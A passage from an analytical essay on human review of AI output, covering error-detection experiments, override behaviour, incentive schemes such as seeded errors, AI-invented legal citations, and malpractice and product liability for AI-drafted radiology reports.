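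*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display helps reviewers catch an AI agent's errors. The agent browses the web to answer questions, such as how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In one study, 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a summary that linked each claim to a screenshot, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They wrongly doubted 8, 17 and 0 per cent of the right answers, respectively.

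These percentages come from 23 judgments of wrong answers and 12 of right ones for each display, and each display had different questions. The participants' explanations are more informative, because people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly, so a flowchart of the plan could reassure people without helping them find errors.

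The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Noticing an error may also not be enough to correct it. In six runs of an earlier trial with the aquarium question, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer.

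### What people override

Reviewers can improve on a machine if they override it more often when it is wrong. Chanda's physicians did this to some extent. They ended up with a different answer from the AI in 10 per cent of decisions where it was right, and corrected it in 34 per cent where it was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw a computer's risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

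The hotline staff knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account, so they had independent grounds for doubting the score. Many reviewers lack such grounds, including anyone who sees only the AI's output and the AI's reasons for it. The Dratsch experiment suggests that experience also matters, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

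Reviewers who have information that an algorithm lacks may still override it badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decided on bail with an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked, and to react less to striking events. A court that kept only these judges as reviewers would need far fewer reviewers, but it would first have to identify them.

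People can also override an AI often and still fail to correct its main fault. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports a European Commission experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw them from one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

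The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. They had tended to favour women without an AI, but tended to favour men when they used the discriminatory one. But they didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation.

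Gaudeul and colleagues see this as a reluctance to use algorithms, not as automation bias. The experiment gives no detection rate, because discrimination appears across many choices and no single choice is clearly the AI's error. It does show that frequent overrides are poor evidence of effective review. The professionals also had a reason not to correct the bias, because their pay depended on how well the chosen applicants performed. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. If an employer gives reviewers one goal and expects them to protect another, they may neglect the second even when they understand the risk.

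### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

Setting costs aside, the earlier formula implies that review reduces the number of errors only if

p > f / (d + f)

Given how often Chanda's physicians corrected wrong answers and rejected right ones, their review would have reduced errors only if CORA had been wrong in more than 24 per cent of the decisions. It was wrong in 12.5 per cent, so their review increased the number of errors. They corrected 31 wrong answers but replaced or rejected 67 right ones. Their accuracy with CORA was 82.6 per cent, much higher than when they worked alone, but accepting every answer would have given 87.5 per cent.

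The table applies the same formula to the experiments that give both rates. The last column is the AI error rate above which review by the participants would reduce the number of errors.

| Reviewers | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected or changed | Error rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, Chanda and colleagues | 34% | 10% | 24% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, *Augmentation or erosion* | 20% | 20% | 51% |
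| Very experienced radiologists, *Augmentation or erosion* | 45% | 18% | 28% |
| Programmers, Kaufman and Murali | 49% | 26% | 35% |
| Web-agent users, all displays, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 52% | 8% | 14% |

An operator should not use these figures as thresholds. Both rates would probably change if errors became rarer, and a programmer who doubts a correct statement may check again before doing damage. The formula also gives every error equal weight. Chanda's physicians would still reduce the expected harm if a missed error did more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a false alarm. Review by a less accurate person can therefore make sense when a false alarm leads only to another scan but a missed error leaves a cancer untreated. It makes much less sense when the two mistakes are about equally harmful.

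Several medical trials have compared doctors who use an AI with the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which some of 50 physicians had access to GPT-4. Access did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources.

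Later trials found more benefit from combining doctors with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two. In one, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. The results therefore support giving doctors AI, but they don't establish that its work needs a doctor's review.

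*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "synergy" to mean that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. This requires the person to intervene when the AI's output is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that synergy was not the usual result. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person was the more accurate partner and to reduce it when the AI was.

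That is a problem for the argument from residual liability, because AI is becoming more accurate than people in some high-risk work. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases the AI was right 83 per cent of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

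Microsoft compared the AI with physicians but did not test physicians as reviewers of its work. A doctor may recognise a bad diagnosis even if she could not have done better alone, and she may know things about a real patient that a simulated case leaves out. But the figures give a rough idea of how selective she would have to be in overruling the AI. Suppose she is right on 36 per cent of the very hard cases that the AI gets wrong, and always corrects those. She would still increase the number of wrong diagnoses if she overturned more than about 7 per cent of the AI's correct diagnoses.

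## Keeping reviewers attentive when errors are rare

Participants in the detection experiments had plenty of errors to find. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, one draft in 200 contains an error on average, and a reviewer could approve the other 199 unread with the same result. Her employer usually can't see whether she read them. A reviewer who responds rationally to how she is paid may therefore check less as the AI improves, even if she knows its true error rate and has no bias towards machines.

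### Why paying for accuracy becomes expensive

Suppose careful attention costs a reviewer $2 an item in time and tedium, and raises her detection rate from zero to 60 per cent. The employer can't observe attention, so it pays a reward, R, for each item that turns out to be correct. An item is correct with probability 1 − p if she ignores it and 1 − 0.4p if she pays attention. Attention raises her expected reward by 0.6pR, so she makes the effort only if

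0.6pR ≥ $2

R has to be about $67 at an error rate of 5 per cent and about $667 at 0.5 per cent. In the second case, the employer pays nearly all of the $667 for items the AI got right.

If a missed error costs the employer $5,000, a reviewer's attention at the lower error rate prevents $15 of expected harm an item. That attention costs the reviewer only $2, so both sides could gain from it. But the employer would have to pay about $665 an item to get it, so the employer will go without. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, they find that a firm may delay adopting the better AI, run it without review and accept the failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The problem is smaller if the AI is predictably weak at certain tasks, because people then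 know where to look.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more general results. In their model, the reviewer chooses how much effort to make, effort has diminishing returns, and pay for an item can't be negative. If pay is linear in the number of correct items, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort is at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that level. Random spot checks don't help, because an audited item is no more likely than any other to contain an error.

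A broader theorem covers every payment rule based only on which items were correct, including bonuses for high overall accuracy. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, expected pay must be at least C log(1/p), which grows far more slowly than 1/p but still without limit as p approaches zero.

The proof requires a single rule to work at every error rate, but an employer can do better by rewriting its rule as the AI improves. Suppose it pays a bonus only when a batch of 200 items is entirely correct. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, an attentive reviewer earns the bonus 67 per cent of the time and an inattentive one 37 per cent. Attention to the whole batch costs the reviewer $400, so a bonus of about $1,320 is enough, which averages $4.40 an item. If the error rate then fell to 0.05 per cent, the scheme would cost about $34 an item with batches of 200, but still $4.40 with batches of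 2,000. With the larger batches, an attentive reviewer would have a one-in-three chance of checking 2,000 items for no bonus, and few people would accept that risk without much higher pay. The employer would also have to do the work it hired the reviewer for, which is finding out whether every item was right.

Penalties are cheaper than rewards, if the employer can impose them. Suppose it could fine the reviewer $667 for each missed error. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, an attentive reviewer would pay an average of $1.33 an item in fines, so flat pay of $3.33 an item would cover both the fines and her effort. Yin and colleagues exclude such fines by assuming that pay can't fall below zero. That assumption is realistic for most employees, but less so for a professional whom a court can fine.

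An employer may also stop asking for careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker whose careful work always succeeds and whose merely adequate work succeeds with probability q. To get careful work, the firm must pay at least

(cost of careful work − cost of adequate work) / (1 − q)

for each success. They assume that AI makes adequate work cheaper by a larger amount than it makes careful work cheaper, which widens the gap.

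Suppose, with invented figures, that a success is worth $100 to the firm and q is 0.8. AI cuts the worker's cost of careful work from $10 to $8, and of adequate work from $6 to $1. The pay needed for careful work rises from $20 to $35, so the firm's profit on it would fall from $80 to $65. If the worker has no better option elsewhere, the firm can earn $79 by paying $1 for adequate work, so it switches. The worker loses the $10 she had earned above her costs, and the firm earns $1 less than it did before AI. Fahn and colleagues find that workers who can adopt AI on their own will do so even when the outcome harms both sides.

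Better AI can also raise reviewers' pay. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) model finance workers and find that better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed when the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay her more to motivate her.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Yin and colleagues propose seeded checks. The employer replaces the AI's output on a random share of items with output it knows to be wrong, and pays the reviewer a bonus if she corrects it. Her chance of earning the bonus then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes. If the employer seeds 5 per cent of items, a bonus of b makes attention worthwhile when 0.05 × 0.6 × b is at least $2, so b must be at least about $67.

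| Error rate | Reward per correct item | Expected reward per item reviewed | Bonus per seeded error caught | Expected bonus per item reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $67 | $65 | $67 | $2 |
| 0.5% | $667 | $665 | $67 | $2 |

When effort can vary, a reviewer who is indifferent to risk chooses the level e at which

ρb × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here ρ is the share of seeded items, q′(e) is the extra detection from a little more effort, and c′(e) is the burden of that extra effort on the reviewer. The formula doesn't include the AI's error rate.

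The employer also has to produce the deliberately wrong outputs, pay reviewers for the time they spend on them and make sure that none reaches a customer. Seeded checks hold down the cost of keeping reviewers attentive, but that attention is still worth less as the AI's own errors become rarer.

The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise seeded items before reading them carefully, because they will then check only those. Yin and colleagues suggest using real mistakes that the AI made and people corrected. These may go out of date, since a new model can fail in different ways. Artificial errors are easier to produce in quantity, but they have to look like natural ones.

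The scheme still works if reviewers can recognise some of the seeded items, but it costs more. Suppose they spot half of them at a glance. Only 2.6 per cent of the remaining items are then seeded, so the bonus has to rise to about $130. Reviewers also collect this bonus on the obvious items without effort, and the cost per item rises from $2 to $5.20.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated reviewers who behave as the model assumes, so real reviewers may respond differently. Combined with a method for choosing which items to send to people, the scheme estimated public opinion as precisely as other methods for about 80 per cent less money. It kept an advantage when the simulated reviewers were less responsive to pay than the employer expected.

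Airports have some experience with planted errors. Many baggage scanners have a feature called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether she found it. One reason to do this is that people miss rare targets even when looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

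In later experiments, Wolfe and other colleagues found that people had become less willing to report targets, but no worse at telling them from other objects. Brief practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped them keep reporting targets when these became rare again. Seeded checks might have a similar effect, since planting errors in 5 per cent of items makes errors about 11 times as common when the AI errs 0.5 per cent of the time. But reviewers who report errors more readily will probably raise more false alarms too. It is also uncertain how far results from searching images apply to checking a contract or a diagnosis.

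### Incentives and accountability in experiments

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the best-known test of whether better AI makes people careless. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Some recruiters had no AI, some had one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, and some had one that was right about 85 per cent. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application.

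The evidence that recruiters with the better AI also made worse decisions is weaker. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker AI and 74.4 per cent with the better one. The difference was clearer on a measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence, but it was only just statistically significant. The two groups also read different descriptions of their AI, as having performed "very well" or "well", and this wording may have influenced them.

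The recruiters also overrode the better AI. They were right 74.4 per cent of the time with an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time, so they must have overridden it on more than one application in ten, and mostly when it was right. They seem to have put in less effort without giving up their own opinions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, yet gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy in that study was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest.

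Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested whether money can make people think for themselves. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/(γ + β)

where P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of her effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If effort costs 1 and the reward and penalty add up to 10, she accepts the AI's answer unless she is more than 10 percentage points more likely to be right.

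The experiment gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they could accept the AI's label or classify it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had classified the photograph themselves. The last group also earned 3 pence, with a bonus of 6 pence for classifying photographs themselves when the AI had low confidence.

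| Payment | Accepted the AI's label outright | Accuracy | Accuracy where people outperform the AI | Photographs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

The bonus on every photograph changed what people clicked more than how well they judged. Participants in that group often chose to solve a photograph and then submitted the AI's label, and some said they did it for the money. The targeted bonus improved accuracy where people had most to contribute, but it slowed them down. They gave roughly 15 right answers in the five minutes, compared with 16 for the group without a bonus.

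Seeded checks would be harder to exploit in this way, because copying the AI's answer on a seeded item never earns the bonus. But the experiment doesn't test rare errors. Holstein and colleagues chose a third of the photographs because people did better on them than the AI.

Being accountable for their decisions can also help reviewers stay attentive. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in an experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no difference, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors.

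### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers are personally responsible for the documents they sign. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets judges punish a lawyer who cites a non-existent case, and many judges have done so even when the mistake was unintentional. Checking that a citation exists is also easier than most kinds of review. If personal penalties were enough to make people check AI output, invented citations should be rare.

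Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it held 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 matters, somebody cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support, which a reader can't detect just by confirming that the case exists.

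Most of the US entries involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October and found 885 such entries and 587 that involved a lawyer. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Only 158 of the 587 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. The sums include opponents' legal fees as well as fines.

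Penalties vary widely. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, found individual Rule 11 fines of $250 to $7,500. An Oregon court fined one lawyer $15,500, using a formula based on fake citations and quotations (NWSidebar, *Parade of Horribles*, 2026). In an Alabama case, the court suspended a lawyer for three months and ordered him and his firm to pay more than $47,000 in fees (UIC Law Library, *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*). An appeals court only reminded a lawyer to take care, though one judge dissented (UIC Law Library, *Oozing Into the Courts*).

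The typical penalty may be too small to justify the cost of checking. Suppose it takes $300 of a lawyer's time to check every citation in a brief, one brief in 20 contains an invented citation, and half of those are discovered. A lawyer who considered only the money would check if the penalty were above $12,000, four times the median. If only one brief in 200 contained an invented citation, the penalty would have to exceed $120,000, which is more than the largest sum in Vaquill's analysis, $110,204. Lawyers also risk suspension, lost clients and embarrassment, so many presumably have reason to check anyway.

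Courts also punish lawyers for how they behave after someone finds the error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for their misleading statements to the court. Vaquill quotes later decisions where judges said a franker lawyer would probably have received a lighter sanction. This encourages lawyers to own up, but it also lowers the expected penalty for anyone who skips the check and plans to apologise if caught.

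Some lawyers who sign a filing containing AI errors are not fined. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

Faster checking might do more than larger fines. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?* that lawyers give lack of time as their reason for not checking. They tested AI systems on excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. The best, an agent using GPT-5, found 84 per cent of the errors, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false. A lawyer who used it would still have to look up many sound citations.

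Rodriguez argues that the present sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, and Liu and colleagues also doubt that sanctions are solving the problem. The cases show that hundreds of lawyers relied on material they hadn't properly checked, despite the risk of losing money or their licences. But this doesn't prove that penalties have no effect, because nobody knows how many filings used AI, how many of those a lawyer checked, or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't track all fake citations.

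The number of cases with invented citations could rise even while lawyers became more careful. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) reports that nearly 70 per cent of surveyed lawyers used AI for legal research. If use has grown faster than the number of cases, the rate of invented citations per AI-assisted filing has fallen. The AI may also have changed. Liu and colleagues found that 1.2 per cent of citations were invented or mismatched in the best GPT-4o version from 2024, and 6.6 per cent in GPT-5.1, which also cited more cases per document than early models. Opponents also have more reason to search for fakes. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* explains that they can now ask the court to make the other side pay for the time they spent.

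Courts could learn more by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each year, including filings nobody has challenged. If they also recorded which filings used AI, they could compare how the rate of invented citations changed in courts that raised their fines with how it changed in courts that didn't.

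## Who is liable after a person has approved the output

Suppose an AI draft report omits a pneumothorax, a radiologist approves it without noticing, and the patient's lung collapses after the hospital sends her home. She can sue the radiologist, the hospital that employs him and the software's developer. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases in which payments in radiology averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025. About 71 per cent of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 28 per cent in other specialties.

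### The reviewer's negligence

To win a negligence claim against the radiologist, the patient must prove that he owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. The United States and Germany both use this test but apply it differently (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). In the US, a lay jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. A German court usually appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the matter.

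The radiologist has to do what a competent colleague would do in the circumstances. If the pneumothorax was so faint that most careful radiologists would have missed it, he was not negligent.

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted report adopts it as his own, so he can't defend himself merely by pointing out that an AI wrote it. The signature doesn't prove that he took care, and it helps him only if other evidence supports it, such as a log showing that he opened the images, compared them with the earlier scan and edited the draft. A log showing that he approved the report after four seconds would help the patient's case.

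American courts sometimes decide how much care is enough with the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. This is close to the employer's own comparison of what a check costs and what it saves, except that L includes losses the employer would not otherwise pay for.

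Suppose two more minutes on each X-ray would cost $10 and catch one more harmful error in every 10,000 reports. At $344,000 an error, the extra time would prevent about $34 of expected harm per report, so a radiologist who skipped it would be negligent. If the AI improved until those two minutes caught only one more error in every 100,000 reports, they would prevent about $3.44 of expected harm per report, and skipping them would not be negligent. Under this formula, a better AI reduces the amount of checking a radiologist must do to avoid negligence.

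Courts may not apply the negligence standard so neatly. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, points out that some diagnostic systems detect patterns in an image that people can't see, so even a careful doctor could not verify the output. Htin also expects hindsight to influence courts, which may infer from the harm that somebody failed to take a precaution.

### Why the employer still pays

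If the radiologist was negligent, the hospital usually has to pay as well. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Some legal systems let the employer reclaim the money from the employee, but employers seldom try, and few employees could pay $344,000.

In theory, employers can avoid liability more easily under German law, because they can defeat this kind of claim by proving that they chose and supervised the employee carefully. But a patient who has a treatment contract with the hospital can sue under the contract instead, and the law then treats the radiologist's fault as the hospital's own.

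The radiologist's approval can therefore protect the hospital only by helping to prove that he took care. If he read the image properly and still missed the pneumothorax, the hospital is not liable for negligence on his part. The patient then bears the cost of her collapsed lung herself, unless she has a claim against somebody else. In that case nobody has covered the residual liability in the sense meant in the argument for keeping human reviewers, and the review has made it harder for her to recover her loss from the hospital.

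The hospital itself can also be negligent, for example if it buys software that nobody has tested on patients like its own, or schedules more reports than anyone could read properly. A reviewer's signature does not rebut that claim, and thousands of signatures at 20-second intervals would support it. Htin would also treat an operator as negligent if it relies on a human reviewer without designing the work around what people can do. The operator would have to show reviewers when the AI is uncertain, for instance, and train them on its typical failures. Htin is proposing how courts should develop the law, not describing what they now require.

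Liability can differ if the reviewer is not an employee. Many American radiologists belong to independent practices, and a hospital is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence. Courts make exceptions, such as when the patient reasonably believed that the doctor worked for the hospital. But an operator that wants to shift liability will usually shift more of it by buying reviews from an outside firm with its own insurance than by hiring a reviewer. The idea that people will keep their jobs because they take on liability therefore applies better to independent professionals than to staff.

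### The developer's liability in the United States

Product liability in the US is mainly state law. A patient can argue that a product departed from its intended design, that the design was unsafe, or that the warnings were inadequate. Claims about design and warnings often depend on what was reasonable, so they can resemble negligence claims even in states that call the liability strict. Courts have not settled when software alone counts as a product. Even where it does, one wrong draft doesn't prove a defective design, because a well-designed model can still make mistakes.

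A human reviewer may protect the developer from liability more than the employer. Most states accept the "learned intermediary" doctrine for drugs and medical devices, under which a manufacturer meets its duty to warn the patient by warning her doctor. A developer that told radiologists its model often missed small pneumothoraces could use this defence. It could not do so if the software reported directly to patients, because there would be no doctor to warn.

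The reviewer's fault can also reduce the developer's share of the damages. Many states divide damages according to blame, and some make each defendant pay only its own part. If a jury in such a state put 80 per cent of the blame for a $344,000 loss on the radiologist and 20 per cent on the developer for a defective product, the developer would owe about $69,000. The hospital, as the radiologist's employer, would owe the other $275,000.

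### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, is less favourable to developers. It counts software as a product, and one of its recitals states that courts should treat an AI developer as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. Liability is strict, though an injured person must still prove a defect and a causal link.

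A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. A court deciding this must consider the instructions and any reasonably foreseeable use. The developer of the X-ray software could argue that it instructed the radiologist to check every draft. The patient could reply that reviewers foreseeably miss errors, and cite the experiments in which they missed a third or more. Courts have not yet decided which argument is stronger.

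The Directive also makes the patient's case easier to prove. If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

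Once the patient has established a defect and a causal link, the radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes her. Under Article 13, liability can be reduced only for the fault of the injured person or someone she is responsible for, not for a third party's act or omission. In the earlier example, the patient could therefore claim the whole $344,000 from the developer, not just 20 per cent. The developer may then be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

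The hospital would normally face a claim under national negligence law, because the Directive applies to manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. But the Directive also counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a European hospital that built its own drafting model, as Northwestern did, could face both kinds of claim if it used the model commercially.

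The next table shows who would owe compensation under these rules, assuming that the hospital employs the radiologist, bought the software and made no mistakes of its own.

| Radiologist | Software | Who owes the patient compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent | Not defective | Radiologist and hospital |
| Negligent | Defective | Developer, radiologist and hospital |
| Careful | Defective | Developer |
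| Careful | Not defective | Nobody |

The situation in the last row may not be rare. Most of the pneumothoraces that Northwestern's drafts missed were hard cases, the kind a careful radiologist is also most likely to miss.

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used only for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrong tax return or a badly drafted contract. Negligence and contract law therefore still govern liability for much of the office work in which people expect reviewers to keep their jobs.

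The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Union corrected this date in May from one a day later. Member states have until 9 December to pass the necessary laws, and many are late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished with less than four months left. Twelve other countries had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria has since consulted on a draft, but that its government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December.

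Missing the deadline matters because a directive doesn't by itself give one private party a claim against another. A patient in a country that missed it would have to rely on existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. The rules will also differ somewhat between countries. A developer can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany will keep it for most products.

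The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have helped people who sue for negligence by making it easier to link a defendant's fault to an AI system's output. It would have done little for the X-ray patient, because its recitals excluded harm that followed from a human decision when the AI had only given information or advice. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while centre-right members said that Europe needed less regulation.

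### Contracts that move the bill

A contract can decide who ultimately bears the loss, but usually only between the parties who signed it. If the hospital's contract makes the developer reimburse it for wrong drafts, the patient can still sue the hospital. The hospital then has to recover the money from the developer, and may recover little if the developer is insolvent. Article 15 of the Directive also prevents a developer from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person.

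Contracts matter more when the loss is purely financial, and the customer may have agreed to bear it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. The new Directive wouldn't help the client recover such a loss.

Contracts can also make an approval worth money in itself. Digital Diagnostics promises to reimburse clinics for wrong results only if they have followed the label. A developer could agree to pay for errors only if a qualified person had approved every output. The operator would then have a reason to employ a reviewer, though not necessarily a careful one, because it would need the approval to claim reimbursement even for errors that the reviewer had no realistic chance of catching.

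### How mock jurors judge reviewers

Few courts have ruled on doctors who used AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. Depending on the version, the radiologist had no AI, the AI had missed the problem too, or the AI had flagged it. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

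Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that, in the brain bleed case, about 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had no AI, 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it. The difference between the first two figures is small enough to be due to chance. A radiologist who approves a wrong AI output may therefore gain little protection from the AI having made the same mistake, while one who overrules a correct warning is much more likely to be found liable.

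Information about error rates helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third if they knew the AI's false omission rate (the share of its "normal" results that are wrong). Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

Jurors may be reasonable to expect more care after a warning, but how much a warning should count depends on how many false ones the AI gives. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of them along with 98 normal scans. Only about 16 per cent of its warnings are right. A juror who doesn't know this could easily treat a warning almost as proof that the radiologist was careless.

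Bernstein's group published a second experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75 per cent found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning. When he had also read it beforehand without the AI, 53 per cent did.

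The extra reading improved only the radiologist's defence, since the patient in the story had irreversible brain damage either way. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says radiology practices face a trade-off, because reading twice takes longer but reduces liability when the radiologist misses something. According to an earlier AJMC report (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the problem, as it did for the X-ray patient.

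Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether experts judge doctors the same way lay people do. They asked 1,202 American adults, 248 German physicians and 1,358 German adults about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor chose her chemotherapy dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. The table shows participants' average rating of how reasonable the doctor's decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

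| Participants | Standard advice, accepted | Standard advice, rejected | Non-standard advice, accepted | Non-standard advice, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
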